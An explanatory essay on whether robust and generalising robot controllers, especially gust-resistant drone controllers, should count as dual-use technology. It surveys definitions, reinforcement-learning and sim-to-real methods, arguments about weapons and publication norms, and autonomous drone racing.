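# Is robust robot control a dual-use technology? The arguments, the cases and what researchers have written

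## Background: dual use, robustness and generalisation in robot control

Robot control is the part of robotics that turns a machine's sensor readings into movement, using a program called a controller. A controller is robust if it keeps working when wind, rough ground or a worn motor makes conditions differ from those its designers planned for. It generalises if it copes with tasks, places or robot bodies that its training did not include. Both properties are useful in rescue and delivery robots. They may also be useful in weapons and surveillance machines, so research on them could be called "dual-use".

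The plainest example of dual use is a method that keeps a small drone steady in gusts, which helps both medical couriers and armed drones. According to *5G intelligent airport platform for UAV blood transport in Shenzhen China*, drones carrying blood in Shenzhen completed 11,784 flights between January 2024 and August 2025, and bad weather grounded them on 10.75% of the recorded days. Airspace restrictions, which no controller can fix, grounded them on 27.69% of days. *Implementation of drone based delivery of medical supplies in North-East India* reports that high wind and drizzle forced a medical drone into an emergency landing in Manipur. *Weather constraints on global drone flyability* (Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues, 2021) compared weather records with manufacturers' limits and estimated that common drones can fly safely for a median of 5.7 hours a day worldwide, against 20.4 hours for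 weather-resistant models.

Soldiers face the same limits. Many Ukrainian units scout the front line with the DJI Mavic 3, a commercial camera drone that works only in winds below about 12 metres per second, according to *Russia turns to an old ally in its war against Ukrainian drones*. A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press that flying in high winds drains the batteries (*Ukraine's jam-proof drones have one weakness*, 2026).

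*GustPilot* (Habel, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a typical study of this problem, compared a new low-level controller with a standard one over 80 flights. A 50-gram quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) flew through gates while fans blew at it. The new controller scored 94.6% on a composite of gates passed, collisions avoided and flights finished, and the standard one scored 36.0%. The composite falls to zero when no flight in a scenario finishes, as happened to the standard controller in two of the four scenarios. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, though it is still large. The new controller's equations include the drone's mass, arm length and motor limits, but no term for what the drone is carrying or why.

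### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The older meaning of "dual use" contrasts civilian use with military use, and export law still uses it. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the current EU regulation, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military purposes. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, dates the first EU legislation on such items to 1994. US export rules use similar wording and add terrorism to the list of military applications.

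Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit the US Office of Technology Assessment with coining the term "dual use" in the 1990s. The philosopher John Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, cites a 1993 report by that office on weapons of mass destruction and claims only that the term is at least that old. The idea is certainly older. According to *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Pentagon began to pursue a dual-use investment strategy in the early 1980s, in which having both commercial and military applications was a reason to fund research.

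The broader meaning contrasts beneficial and harmful uses, and much of it was developed in biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, trace the most widely accepted version to the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. That version covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that someone could directly divert to harmful uses, or that could threaten public health, the environment or national security. Forge describes the general form as a technology with a primary purpose that is good, or at least not bad, and a bad secondary use that its developers did not intend.

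Writers on AI have used both meanings, sometimes in the same sentence, as in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that the definitions conflict. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on language processing, proposes a narrower definition that covers only the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This excludes accidental harms such as biased translations.

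From here on, "dual-use" means having a beneficial intended use and a possible harmful one, except in discussions of export law. Righetti and Boulanin, who propose publication rules for robotics, also use this broad meaning. "Misuse" means using a work for a harmful purpose that its makers did not intend.

Military use and misuse are therefore different, and people disagree about how far they overlap. Righetti and Boulanin hold that military use is not necessarily misuse. Forge counts all weapons innovation as a bad use, even when a friendly state does it for national defence, though he says he is assuming this without argument. People who share his assumption will see a drone defending Ukraine as a harmful application of robotics, but others may see it as a benefit, and no fact about controllers settles the disagreement.

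The broad meaning is too broad because almost everything fits it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which accounts for at least half of knife crimes, though nobody blames the manufacturer. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Forge defines dual use by actual circumstances. On his definition, an item is dual-use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that it will end up in an improvised one. The classification can therefore change with time and place. A gust controller, for example, could become dual-use once armed groups fly small drones.

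### How a learned controller works

Robot control is a repeating loop in which sensors measure the robot's state (joint angles, tilt, acceleration, sometimes camera images), a program computes a command, and the motors carry it out. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates for the layers of control in legged robots. At the top, navigation and planning run fewer than 30 times a second. Below them, the program that places the feet issues commands roughly 50 to 200 times a second, and below that, a motor-level loop runs about 200 to 1,000 times a second.

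A learned controller turns measurements into commands using a policy, usually written $\pi$. For locomotion, the policy is normally a small neural network with fewer than 10 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. It often outputs a target position for each joint, which a conventional motor controller converts into torque. In the *GustPilot* drone, the policy outputs a desired velocity instead, and the low-level controller calculates the thrust.

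Most such policies come from reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward. A programmer writes the reward. Habel and colleagues rewarded closeness to the centre of the gate and a straight approach, and subtracted 10 for a collision. The algorithm then tries actions, and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. What it tries to maximise is the expected return:

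$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random outcomes. The *GustPilot* policy needed 45 million steps of practice. That much practice on a real drone would break many propellers, so the policy was trained in simulation, with 16 copies running in parallel.

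### From simulation to a real robot

A controller often performs worse on hardware than in simulation, a loss roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) distinguishes two gaps that this term often conflates. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap, which is what matters to someone who wants a working robot, is the difference in expected return when the same policy runs in each, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$.

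When a policy trained in simulation fails on a real robot, the causes are mostly ordinary. Real motors respond with a delay that simulated motors lack. A real battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less torque than the policy expects. Simplified models cannot fully capture turbulence. Training can widen the gap, because a policy may earn a high return by exploiting an error in the simulator, and that behaviour then fails in the real world.

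Engineers use system identification to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. They measure the real robot, including its motor response and delays, and set the simulator to match. Frey and colleagues credit system identification of the motors with letting walking policies run on real hardware without further training.

Domain randomisation varies the physics of an imperfect simulator instead of correcting them. Each practice run draws new values, so the policy has to find behaviour that works across the whole range, which with luck includes the real robot. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the ranges for one drone. Thrust and inertia vary by up to 10% either way, random forces of up to a tenth of the vehicle's weight push on it, and noise corrupts the sensor readings. The drawback, as Frey and colleagues note, is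 that the policy is an average solution and fits no particular robot best.

Online adaptation partly avoids this drawback by estimating conditions while the robot moves. The drone controller in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) first learned, from 12 minutes of flight data, what the aerodynamics of different winds have in common. In flight, it updates only a small set of coefficients that describe the current wind. In wind-tunnel tests at speeds of up to 12.1 metres per second, it tracked its course more accurately than the leading adaptive controllers of the time. That speed is roughly the Mavic 3's wind limit, though the tests used a different drone in a laboratory.

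Simulated wind does not have to be very realistic to train a robust drone controller, according to Huang (2026) in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*. Huang trained policies under five levels of wind model, from still air to a detailed simulation of the lower atmosphere, and tested each policy on every level. Training with simple random gusts, which takes the least computation apart from still air, gave the best results in every test. A classical controller with no training never crashed. Robustness was limited by control authority, which is how much corrective force the motors can produce. These results come from simulated hovering, so they may not carry over to fast flight. Together with the *GustPilot* experiment, they indicate that a good deal of drone robustness comes from ordinary control engineering and strong motors. In *GustPilot*,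 both versions had the same learned design on top, and the gain over the baseline came from the conventional low-level controller.

Aljalbout and colleagues also argue that nobody can build a perfect simulator and nobody needs to, because a policy that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality will transfer anyway. Robustness is therefore part of what makes simulation-trained robots work outside the simulator. This gives researchers an everyday reason to pursue it, so its presence in a paper is weak evidence of any military aim.

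The limits of generalisation also matter for dual use. *GustPilot* describes a drone policy that trained with one gate and one fan, then flew courses with up to six gates and four fans. It also warns that larger drones would require retuning and fresh validation. Frey and colleagues find that the same core algorithms work on many body shapes, so the published method is easier to transfer to a different robot than the trained controller. That difference may be shrinking. Righetti and Boulanin argue that open models which work across many robot bodies are increasingly "misuse-ready" because reusing them takes less engineering.

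### The robust objective and what it costs

Robustness also has a mathematical definition. Ordinary RL maximises the return in one environment. Robust RL considers a set of possible environments and maximises the return in the worst of them:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_P(\pi)$$

$P$ is a possible environment, defined by the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of environments the designer wants to guard against. $J_P(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in $P$. The inner $\min$ gives the policy's lowest expected return across $\mathcal{P}$, and the outer $\arg\max$ selects the policy $\pi^*$ for which that lowest return is highest.

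How conservative a robust policy is depends on the size of the uncertainty set. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, start from a nominal model, such as a simulator, and include every model within a distance $\delta$ of it. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. When $\delta$ is zero, the problem is ordinary RL. They prove that beyond a certain $\delta$, the policy must be optimised for the worst chain of events that the nominal model allows, however improbable. They describe the approach as conservative.

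In an invented example of the trade-off, controller A succeeds in 95% of calm flights and 40% of gusty ones, while controller B succeeds in 85% of calm flights and 80% of gusty ones. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the expected return equals the success rate.

| | Calm | Gusty | Worst case | Average if 10% of flights are gusty | Average if 50% are gusty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
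| Controller A | 95% | 40% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Controller B | 85% | 80% | 80% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

Training only in calm air selects A. The robust objective selects B, because B's worst-case success rate is 80% and A's is 40%. B fails ten more times than A in every hundred calm flights, but forty fewer times in every hundred gusty ones.

Domain randomisation, at least in its basic form, maximises average performance over the environments it samples, so whether it favours A or B depends on how often gusts occur. If $g$ is the share of gusty flights, A succeeds at a rate of $0.95 - 0.55g$ and B at $0.85 - 0.05g$. The rates are equal at $g = 0.2$, with A better below that and B better above it. Papers call both methods "robust", even though they can lead to different choices of machine.

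The share $g$ is partly the operator's choice. A courier service that grounds its drones in bad weather keeps $g$ small and might sensibly buy A. A mountain rescue team or an army unit under attack has to fly in any weather, so it wants B.

### Control, perception and target selection

"Robust" can describe several parts of a robot, and claims about harm often slide between them.

- Control keeps the machine upright and on course.
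- Perception works out what is around it, for example by recognising a landing pad, a person or a vehicle in a camera image.
- Target selection decides which of those things the machine should go to, follow or attack. A person can do this, or software can.

A robot's control can improve without its perception improving. In the *GustPilot* flights, an external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the experiment did not test whether the drone could navigate with its own sensors. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap and the perception gap separately, since a simulator can model forces accurately but still produce unrealistic images. Frey and colleagues report that legged robots increasingly cross rough ground but lack a semantic understanding of it, so they can step over an object without identifying it.

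The war in Ukraine shows the same separation between control and perception. Wind is mainly a problem of control and battery power, while fog is a problem of perception that a better gust controller would not solve. Euromaidan Press relays the account of a Ukrainian reconnaissance pilot near Pokrovsk, who described autumn fogs that shut down aerial surveillance and let Russian troops advance.

Target selection is even further from the subject of most control papers. The *GustPilot* policy receives the position of the next gate as an input and does not choose the gate. Weapons differ in which of these parts they need. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, often after its radio link is lost. It needs control and perception, but a person may already have chosen the target. An autonomous weapon system also needs software for target selection, because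 once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Research on gusts could help either kind of weapon fly better, but would not help with recognising or choosing targets.

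## The arguments for and against treating robust control as dual-use

Few writers discuss robust control on its own. Most who worry about weapons write about AI, autonomy or robotics as a whole, so their arguments only partly apply to something like a controller that compensates for gusts. "Treating" a method as dual-use can also mean anything from adding a sentence about weapons to a paper to keeping the code private, and an argument that justifies adding the sentence may not justify withholding the code.

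### Unreliability as a brake

Autonomous machines often fail in conditions they were not trained for, so people hesitate to rely on them. Robust control makes failure rarer, and would therefore remove a reason not to use harmful machines as well as useful ones. EFF, a US digital-rights group, stated the key premise of this argument in a 2018 white paper for the defence community, where it called research on robustness and safety "a precondition to many types of military applications". The group warned that systems trained by reinforcement learning could misbehave, perhaps catastrophically, in rare weather or when an adversary feeds them strange sensor data. It urged militaries not to deploy such systems before significant breakthroughs.

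Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this weakness brittleness, and give the example of a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. As of September 2025, armies did not widely use fully autonomous robots in combat, according to Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*. That fits the argument, but armies have other reasons to be slow. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as the case study. A better controller would not fix the Navy's process for developing autonomous systems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Navy must improve that process, as Ceder reported in *US Navy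 must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026).

Unreliability does not always stop an army from using a weapon, either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that reportedly has AI-based targeting, among the weapons already in wide use, and they point out that no binding standards govern how countries validate military AI. An army can also make up for unreliable machines with numbers. If one cheap drone reaches its target 60% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of two gets there is $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. Failures caused by gusts are not independent, because both drones fly through the same wind, so an army would still pay for robustness against weather. But unreliability probably limits the use of cheap, expendable weapons the least. It limits delivery drones more, because their operators cannot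 accept crashes in a city street.

### Robustness as accident prevention

Robustness research is also safety research. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of its four main problems, defining it as the ability to withstand adversaries, unusual situations and very rare events. For example, a self-driving car that misreads one odd stop sign can kill someone.

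The argument extends to weapons. If states will build autonomous weapons whatever roboticists publish, and a malfunctioning weapon can kill bystanders or start a war by mistake, then it is better that everyone's weapons behave predictably. EFF accepted this even though it saw robustness as a precondition for military use. It recommended that militaries fund open, international research on robustness and not classify it, because neither the United States nor Russia benefits if the other's weapons react in unanticipated ways during peacetime. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that an accident with a machine that kills when it works correctly is much more dangerous than one with a machine that does harm only when it breaks.

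*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War, a precedent for rivals working together on safety. The comparison with robust control is imperfect because a lock against unauthorised launch does not make a warhead more destructive, while a controller that keeps a drone from drifting into a house also helps it hit a trench. Safety cooperation can also leak secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns of this risk in tests of what AI models know about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

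A lower accident rate can still mean more accidents if an army flies more missions. Suppose that an army flies 1,000 drone missions a year and loses control of the drone in 2% of them, causing 20 accidents. A new controller halves the rate to 1%, and the army now trusts its drones enough to fly 3,000 missions. It then has 30 accidents and three times as many intended strikes. If the army had been going to fly 3,000 missions anyway, the controller would have halved its accidents from 60 to 30. The accident argument and the brake argument therefore both depend on how far reliability determines use. If unreliability does a lot to limit use, greater robustness will not necessarily reduce accidents.

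The trust may also be misplaced. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which researchers tested an RL agent with disturbances chosen to defeat it, instead of the usual random noise, and found failures that random testing would almost never have revealed. A controller trained by domain randomisation, which draws its disturbances at random, could have similar hidden failures.

With weapons, many of the accidents people fear start with a recognition error. A drone with excellent control but poor recognition can fly accurately to the wrong vehicle. The accident argument therefore defends research on perception better than research on control in gusts, except where the feared accident is a crash.

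### Moving a method from civilian to military machines

A method that already works on many machines needs little adaptation to work on another, which may be a weapon. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that many robotics algorithms are inherently dual-use for this reason. They say engineers could already build a tracked vehicle that drives itself, detects soldiers and fires on them by extending methods from self-driving cars and computer vision. They acknowledge that putting the parts together takes real work, but say the necessary skills are not scarce.

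The chips are not scarce either. By their account, the autonomy software of the V-Bat, a military drone that can fly in swarms, runs on a small processor that performs about 100 trillion operations a second. The 2023 US export limit on advanced chips was 48 times as high. Righetti and Boulanin add that ROS, an open software toolkit that roboticists wrote for civilian robots, now supports military robots through a version called ROS-M.

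Verbruggen (2019), in *The Role of Civilian Innovation*, argues that moving civilian technology into military use is harder than people assume. She accepts that civilian research widens what is technically possible, but denies that autonomous weapons automatically follow. A Utrecht University summary of her article gives the main obstacles. Many companies find government contracts too small to justify the bureaucracy. Their employees may refuse to do the work, as Google's did over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. If a company does cooperate, its engineers still have to adapt the technology to a war zone, which takes more than renaming a few variables and "add[ing] a machine gun to it". They also need labelled training data about warfare, which is hard to collect and seldom follows set patterns.

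Other writers see a smaller gap between civilian and military technology. NATO (2020) wrote that military research once produced radar and jet engines for civilians to adapt, but that new dual-use technology now comes mainly from commercial markets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the gap between civilian and military applications is "unusually small" in modern AI. Neither claim quite refutes Verbruggen, who writes about how hard it is for an army to obtain and use what civilians invent. She also names Israel and China as exceptions. Cooperation is relatively easy in Israel, where about 90% of technology workers are veterans, and the line between public and private is blurred in China.

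Most of her obstacles concern defence ministries and their suppliers, and matter much less to a militia that buys quadcopters in a shop or to a country at war whose engineers are eager to help, as in Ukraine. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2022) recommends that manufacturers of civilian drones check who their customers are and install hardware kill switches, which suggests that armies are not the only ones able to convert a drone.

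Her point about data is stronger, and the people on the other side agree with it. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues predicted that the quality and scope of military datasets would be the main limit on autonomous weapons. But the scarcity of this data mainly makes target recognition harder to adapt for military use. It hardly affects flight control, because a gust controller learns in a simulator without labelled images of tanks, and the wind over a battlefield is much the same as over a farm. So control is one of the easier parts of a drone to carry over to military use, though someone still has to retune it for a different airframe.

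### Arms races and legitimate defence

The 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues is mainly about politics. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons replace soldiers, so a government that attacks another country loses fewer of its own people and pays a lower political price.
2. Wars therefore become more frequent, even if each of them kills no more civilians than before.
3. Rival states race to acquire the weapons, and come to see machine learning and robotics as critical defence technologies.
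4. Governments then restrict publication, travel and international collaboration, which damages civilian research.

In their view, better engineering, including greater robustness, will not make autonomous weapons acceptable, because the first step of the argument gets stronger as the weapons get more capable. They support the last step with US visa bans on some Chinese researchers and the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who became the father of China's rocket programme.

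The first two steps are forecasts. The 2024 assessment was that autonomous weapons were not yet central to any country's defence but might become so within five to ten years. It is also unclear how much academic work on control adds to an arms race that governments are funding anyway.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend surprisingly few restrictions on researchers. They oppose limits on basic AI research, which they think would be futile because the code and expertise have already spread around the world. They would regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets, and have universities scrutinise military funding as carefully as they do industry funding. The arms-race argument therefore supports awareness of dual use but counts against most restrictions. Even the label "dual-use" carries some risk. Export law uses the same term, and if the field attached it to every paper on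 walking robots, it might give governments a reason for the restrictions that Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear. In their 2025 paper, they warn that policymakers who are unsure what AI means for national security may over-regulate to be safe.

Some people would deny that military use is a drawback, since states have a right to defend themselves. Stopping other drones is one plainly defensive use of drones. Steckler's paper includes a picture of an interceptor from Merops, an AI-powered system built for this purpose, at a NATO live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025. An interceptor has to chase a moving target in whatever wind is blowing, so its designers badly need robust control.

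Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede part of this in their own impact statement. They write that if an aggressive power built autonomous weapons that nothing else could counter, other countries might have to develop them as a deterrent. They consider this far from certain, and cite a survey in which about 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons. That figure is weak evidence of opinion on piloted drones or interceptors.

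However, the defence argument removes only some uses from the list of harms. Every army, including the aggressor's, can read a paper on the open internet, and so can armed groups. Someone who approves of all the weapons that NATO builds would still count an attack on an airport as misuse.

### What a roboticist can foresee

In a 2019 article in The Conversation, the roboticist Heckman worried that researchers who have no wish to build weapons might inadvertently enable people with minimal expertise to build them. Researchers who can foresee such misuse and can do something about it without giving up too much, the argument goes, ought to do so.

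AI and robotics researchers had recently pledged not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Heckman thought the pledge missed the main danger, which he saw in work that was not about weapons. Hobbyists could already program a drone to find a red bag and follow it. Newer software could track more than 9,000 types of object, and drones had become more manoeuvrable. He asked what would stop someone from strapping an explosive to one. Drones had already dropped explosives on US troops, shut down airports and been used in an attempt to assassinate the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

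He considered three remedies:

- Regulation can keep drones away from airports. It can hardly stop people from making weapons out of shared code and off-the-shelf parts.
- A voluntary agreement like the one that biologists reached at Asilomar in 1975, on the hazards of recombinant DNA, seemed unlikely to him, because so many of the projects in question also have peaceful uses.
- Review boards, like those that oversee experiments on people, could flag projects that someone might weaponise. A board covers only its own institution, but nearly everyone who presents at a robotics conference belongs to one.

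He favoured the boards as a first step, and did not ask anyone to give up the research.

A duty to prevent foreseeable harm is limited by how much researchers can foresee, and Heckman himself says that the future uses of robotics research are hard to imagine. Righetti and Boulanin find that the difficulty varies, because anyone can see that open software for vision-based navigation might guide a drone strike, while the consequences of abstract work may not be clear yet. On that basis, a team that releases flight software has a stronger duty than someone who proves a theorem about the worst case in robust RL.

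Heckman's examples are also mostly about perception. Following a bag and recognising objects are tasks for a camera and a classifier, and only the more manoeuvrable drones involve control. A control researcher could fairly answer that the case against object tracking is stronger than the case against gust rejection. Still, the reviews that Heckman proposes would take little effort, and such a modest duty can be justified even if researchers can foresee little of how their work will be used. The World Economic Forum article makes a much narrower proposal, that professional societies prohibit software that can choose to kill humans. Such a rule would be clear, but it would not apply to control research, so it would leave open the gap that Heckman saw in the pledge.

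### When a label fits everything

One objection is that feedback control, like the kitchen knife, has so many uses that calling it dual-use is uninformative. Thermostats, aircraft, pacemakers and missiles all depend on it. EFF makes a similar point about AI in general, comparing it to computers or the internet rather than to particular weapons such as cruise missiles.

A dual-use label is useful only if it picks out papers that are more likely than average to contribute to harm. Suppose that four of 100 control papers will later contribute to a harmful machine. If a reviewer marks all 100 as dual-use, each marked paper still has a 4% chance of being one of the four, so the label tells readers nothing. Suppose another reviewer marks only the ten papers that come with ready-to-fly software for small outdoor drones, and three of the four are among them. A marked paper now has a 30% chance of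 being one of the four, though the label misses one.

So the objection rules out the broad label but not narrower ones. Righetti and Boulanin narrow the label by application and maturity. They rank drone flight software as riskier than an open-source surgical robot because people are more likely to misuse it directly and can do harm over a larger area. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, narrows the label differently, by asking authors to point out harmful uses that their work leads to directly.

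Judging a single paper can be too narrow, because a paper usually has some weakness that seems to make it harmless. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recommend judging a strand of research, which is larger than a paper and smaller than a field. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, critics objected that nobody could steer its output well enough to run a disinformation campaign. By the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, later research had begun to solve that problem. The *GustPilot* drone relied on motion capture, but by their reasoning its developers should expect somebody to add onboard sensors so that the method can be used outdoors.

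### One paper among many

A researcher might accept all this and still say that one paper makes no difference, because other groups are working on the same problem and will publish soon, and because the paper adds only a small step to a large literature. On this view, the paper's counterfactual contribution to any weapon (the difference between the world with the paper and the world without it) is close to zero.

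How much a paper speeds up a weapon depends on what else its builders are waiting for. In an invented project, separate teams build an attack drone's three parts in parallel. The airframe takes 3 months, target recognition 12 and flight control 6. The drone is ready when the slowest part is, so the total time $T$ is

$$T = \max(a, r, c)$$

where $a$, $r$ and $c$ are the months for the airframe, recognition and control.

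| Situation | Airframe | Recognition | Control | Ready after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No jamming | 3 | 12 | 6 | 12 months |
| No jamming, better control methods | 3 | 12 | 2 | 12 months |
| Jamming | 3 | 12 | 14 | 14 months |
| Jamming, better control methods | 3 | 12 | 8 | 12 months |
| A pilot picks the target, no jamming | 3 | none | 6 | 6 months |
| A pilot picks the target, better control methods | 3 | none | 2 | 3 months |

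If target recognition takes 12 months to develop, published research that cuts the time needed for control from 6 months to 2 doesn't help the builders finish the drone any sooner, because they still have to wait for target recognition. Jamming can make control the slowest part, because it can cut off satellite positioning and the pilot's radio link. If developing control that works without them takes 14 months, research that cuts this to 8 saves the control team six months, but the drone is ready only two months sooner because target recognition still takes 12.

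In the last two rows of the table, a pilot picks the drone's target over a video link, so the drone needs no recognition software. Control is the slowest part from the start, and better methods halve the time. Research on control may therefore do more to speed up simple piloted weapons than the autonomous ones that dominate the debate.

The model leaves out a lot. If one small team builds the parts one after another, the times add together, so cutting work on control from 6 months to 2 shortens the project from 21 months to 17. Control engineers who finish early might help with recognition. A controller can also make a weapon more harmful without making it ready any sooner, for instance by letting it fly in stronger wind.

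Shevlane and Dafoe do not think researchers should excuse themselves because somebody else will publish. They would have a researcher ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The jamming case shows why. Suppose six papers from six laboratories each take one month off control, reducing it from 14 months to 8. If any one paper were missing, control would take 9 months, still less than the 12 for recognition. Each laboratory can therefore truthfully say that the drone would have been ready on the same day without its paper, even though the six papers together brought that day forward by two months.

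That is a good reason not to add up harm one paper at a time, but it does not show that the six laboratories should have withheld their work. If the whole field withheld such work, it would also give up the benefits, including every rescue and delivery drone that would have used the six papers. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's question, a researcher still has to weigh harms against benefits, and both are larger. Their criticism does not apply to a different counterfactual, which is whether the attackers would have worked out the method for themselves.

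### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Computer security researchers who find a flaw commonly warn the vendor and then publish it. The vendor writes a patch, often within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from this practice, and Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly to show that the conclusions may not hold for AI.

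Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain if they can apply the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it themselves. Defenders gain if they learn something new, or if the publication prompts more people to look for a defence. But publication helps defenders only where an effective defence exists and people can adopt it without great expense.

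For a gust controller, the attackers in this zone are probably small weapons makers and armed groups with a few competent engineers. A large state's weapons laboratory employs people who could derive the method themselves, and someone with no technical training could not do much with the equations. Shevlane and Dafoe add that code helps less capable users most, while trained models help those who cannot afford the computing. The point about trained models hardly applies to drones, because their policies are small, take little computing to train and each fit only one airframe. Tested software that runs on many common drones would help an armed group more than either a paper or a trained policy.

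A controller differs from a software flaw most in what defenders can do about it. Defenders can repair a flaw because it is in their own system, but a controller is a capability of the attacker's machine, so the owner of an oil depot who reads a paper on gust rejection has nothing to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe use drones as an example of this problem. When they wrote, there was no cheap, effective remedy for drone attacks on airports and oil facilities, since a drone can approach many different points by many different routes. They compare this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

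Robust control can also help defenders. A gust controller helps an interceptor drone, whereas the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, does not help anyone build a better bunker. The controller may even help the interceptor more than the attacker, because an attacker can often wait for a calm day while the defender has to fly whenever the attack comes. This is a guess about tactics, and it doesn't apply to most of the places that an armed group might attack, because they have no interceptors.

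Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Much of their reasoning concerns AI that imitates people, such as faked voices, which exploits social habits that are hard to change. Their remarks on physical attacks are more relevant to robot control, and suggest that publication also does more harm than good to security when the research is close to small armed drones. Their framework leaves out military instability, so it cannot settle the arms-race argument. It also leaves out all benefits of publishing other than security, which they say may outweigh the harm to security. For a gust controller, those benefits would include medical deliveries in bad weather.

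## Autonomous drone racing, from university laboratories to an arms company's contest

In first-person-view (FPV) drone racing, pilots steer small quadcopters through a course of gates while wearing headsets that show video from the drone's camera. Speeds can exceed 100 km/h. Since 2016, researchers have also raced drones that fly themselves. Two arms companies have helped to found contests for these autonomous drones, Lockheed Martin with AlphaPilot in 2019 and Anduril with the AI Grand Prix in 2026.

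*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) traces the rising speed of autonomous racing drones. The speeds are only roughly comparable because the courses differed.

| Year | Event | Top speed of an autonomous drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Academic race, Daejeon | 0.6 m/s |
| 2018 | Academic race, Madrid | 2.0 m/s |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot, United States | 9.2 m/s |
| 2022 | Swift's races, near Zurich | about 22 m/s |
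| 2025 | Abu Dhabi championship | about 28 m/s |

### How Swift flew

Swift, built by the University of Zurich and Intel, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, published in Nature. During a race, all of the sensing and computing happens on the drone, in a repeating loop:

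1. A camera and an inertial measurement unit (a sensor for acceleration and rotation) record how the drone is moving. Software combines the two to estimate its position and speed, a technique called visual-inertial odometry. The estimate drifts as small errors add up.
2. A neural network finds the corners of the racing gates in the camera image. Using a map of the track, the software works out where the drone must be to see a gate from that angle.
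3. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, combines the two estimates into a better one.
4. A second, small neural network (the policy) takes the result and outputs a total thrust and a rate of rotation. Human pilots give the drone the same kinds of command.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. They rewarded it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, which makes the position estimate more accurate. Training took the equivalent of a month of flight, which a desktop PC simulated in less than an hour, according to the University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted*.

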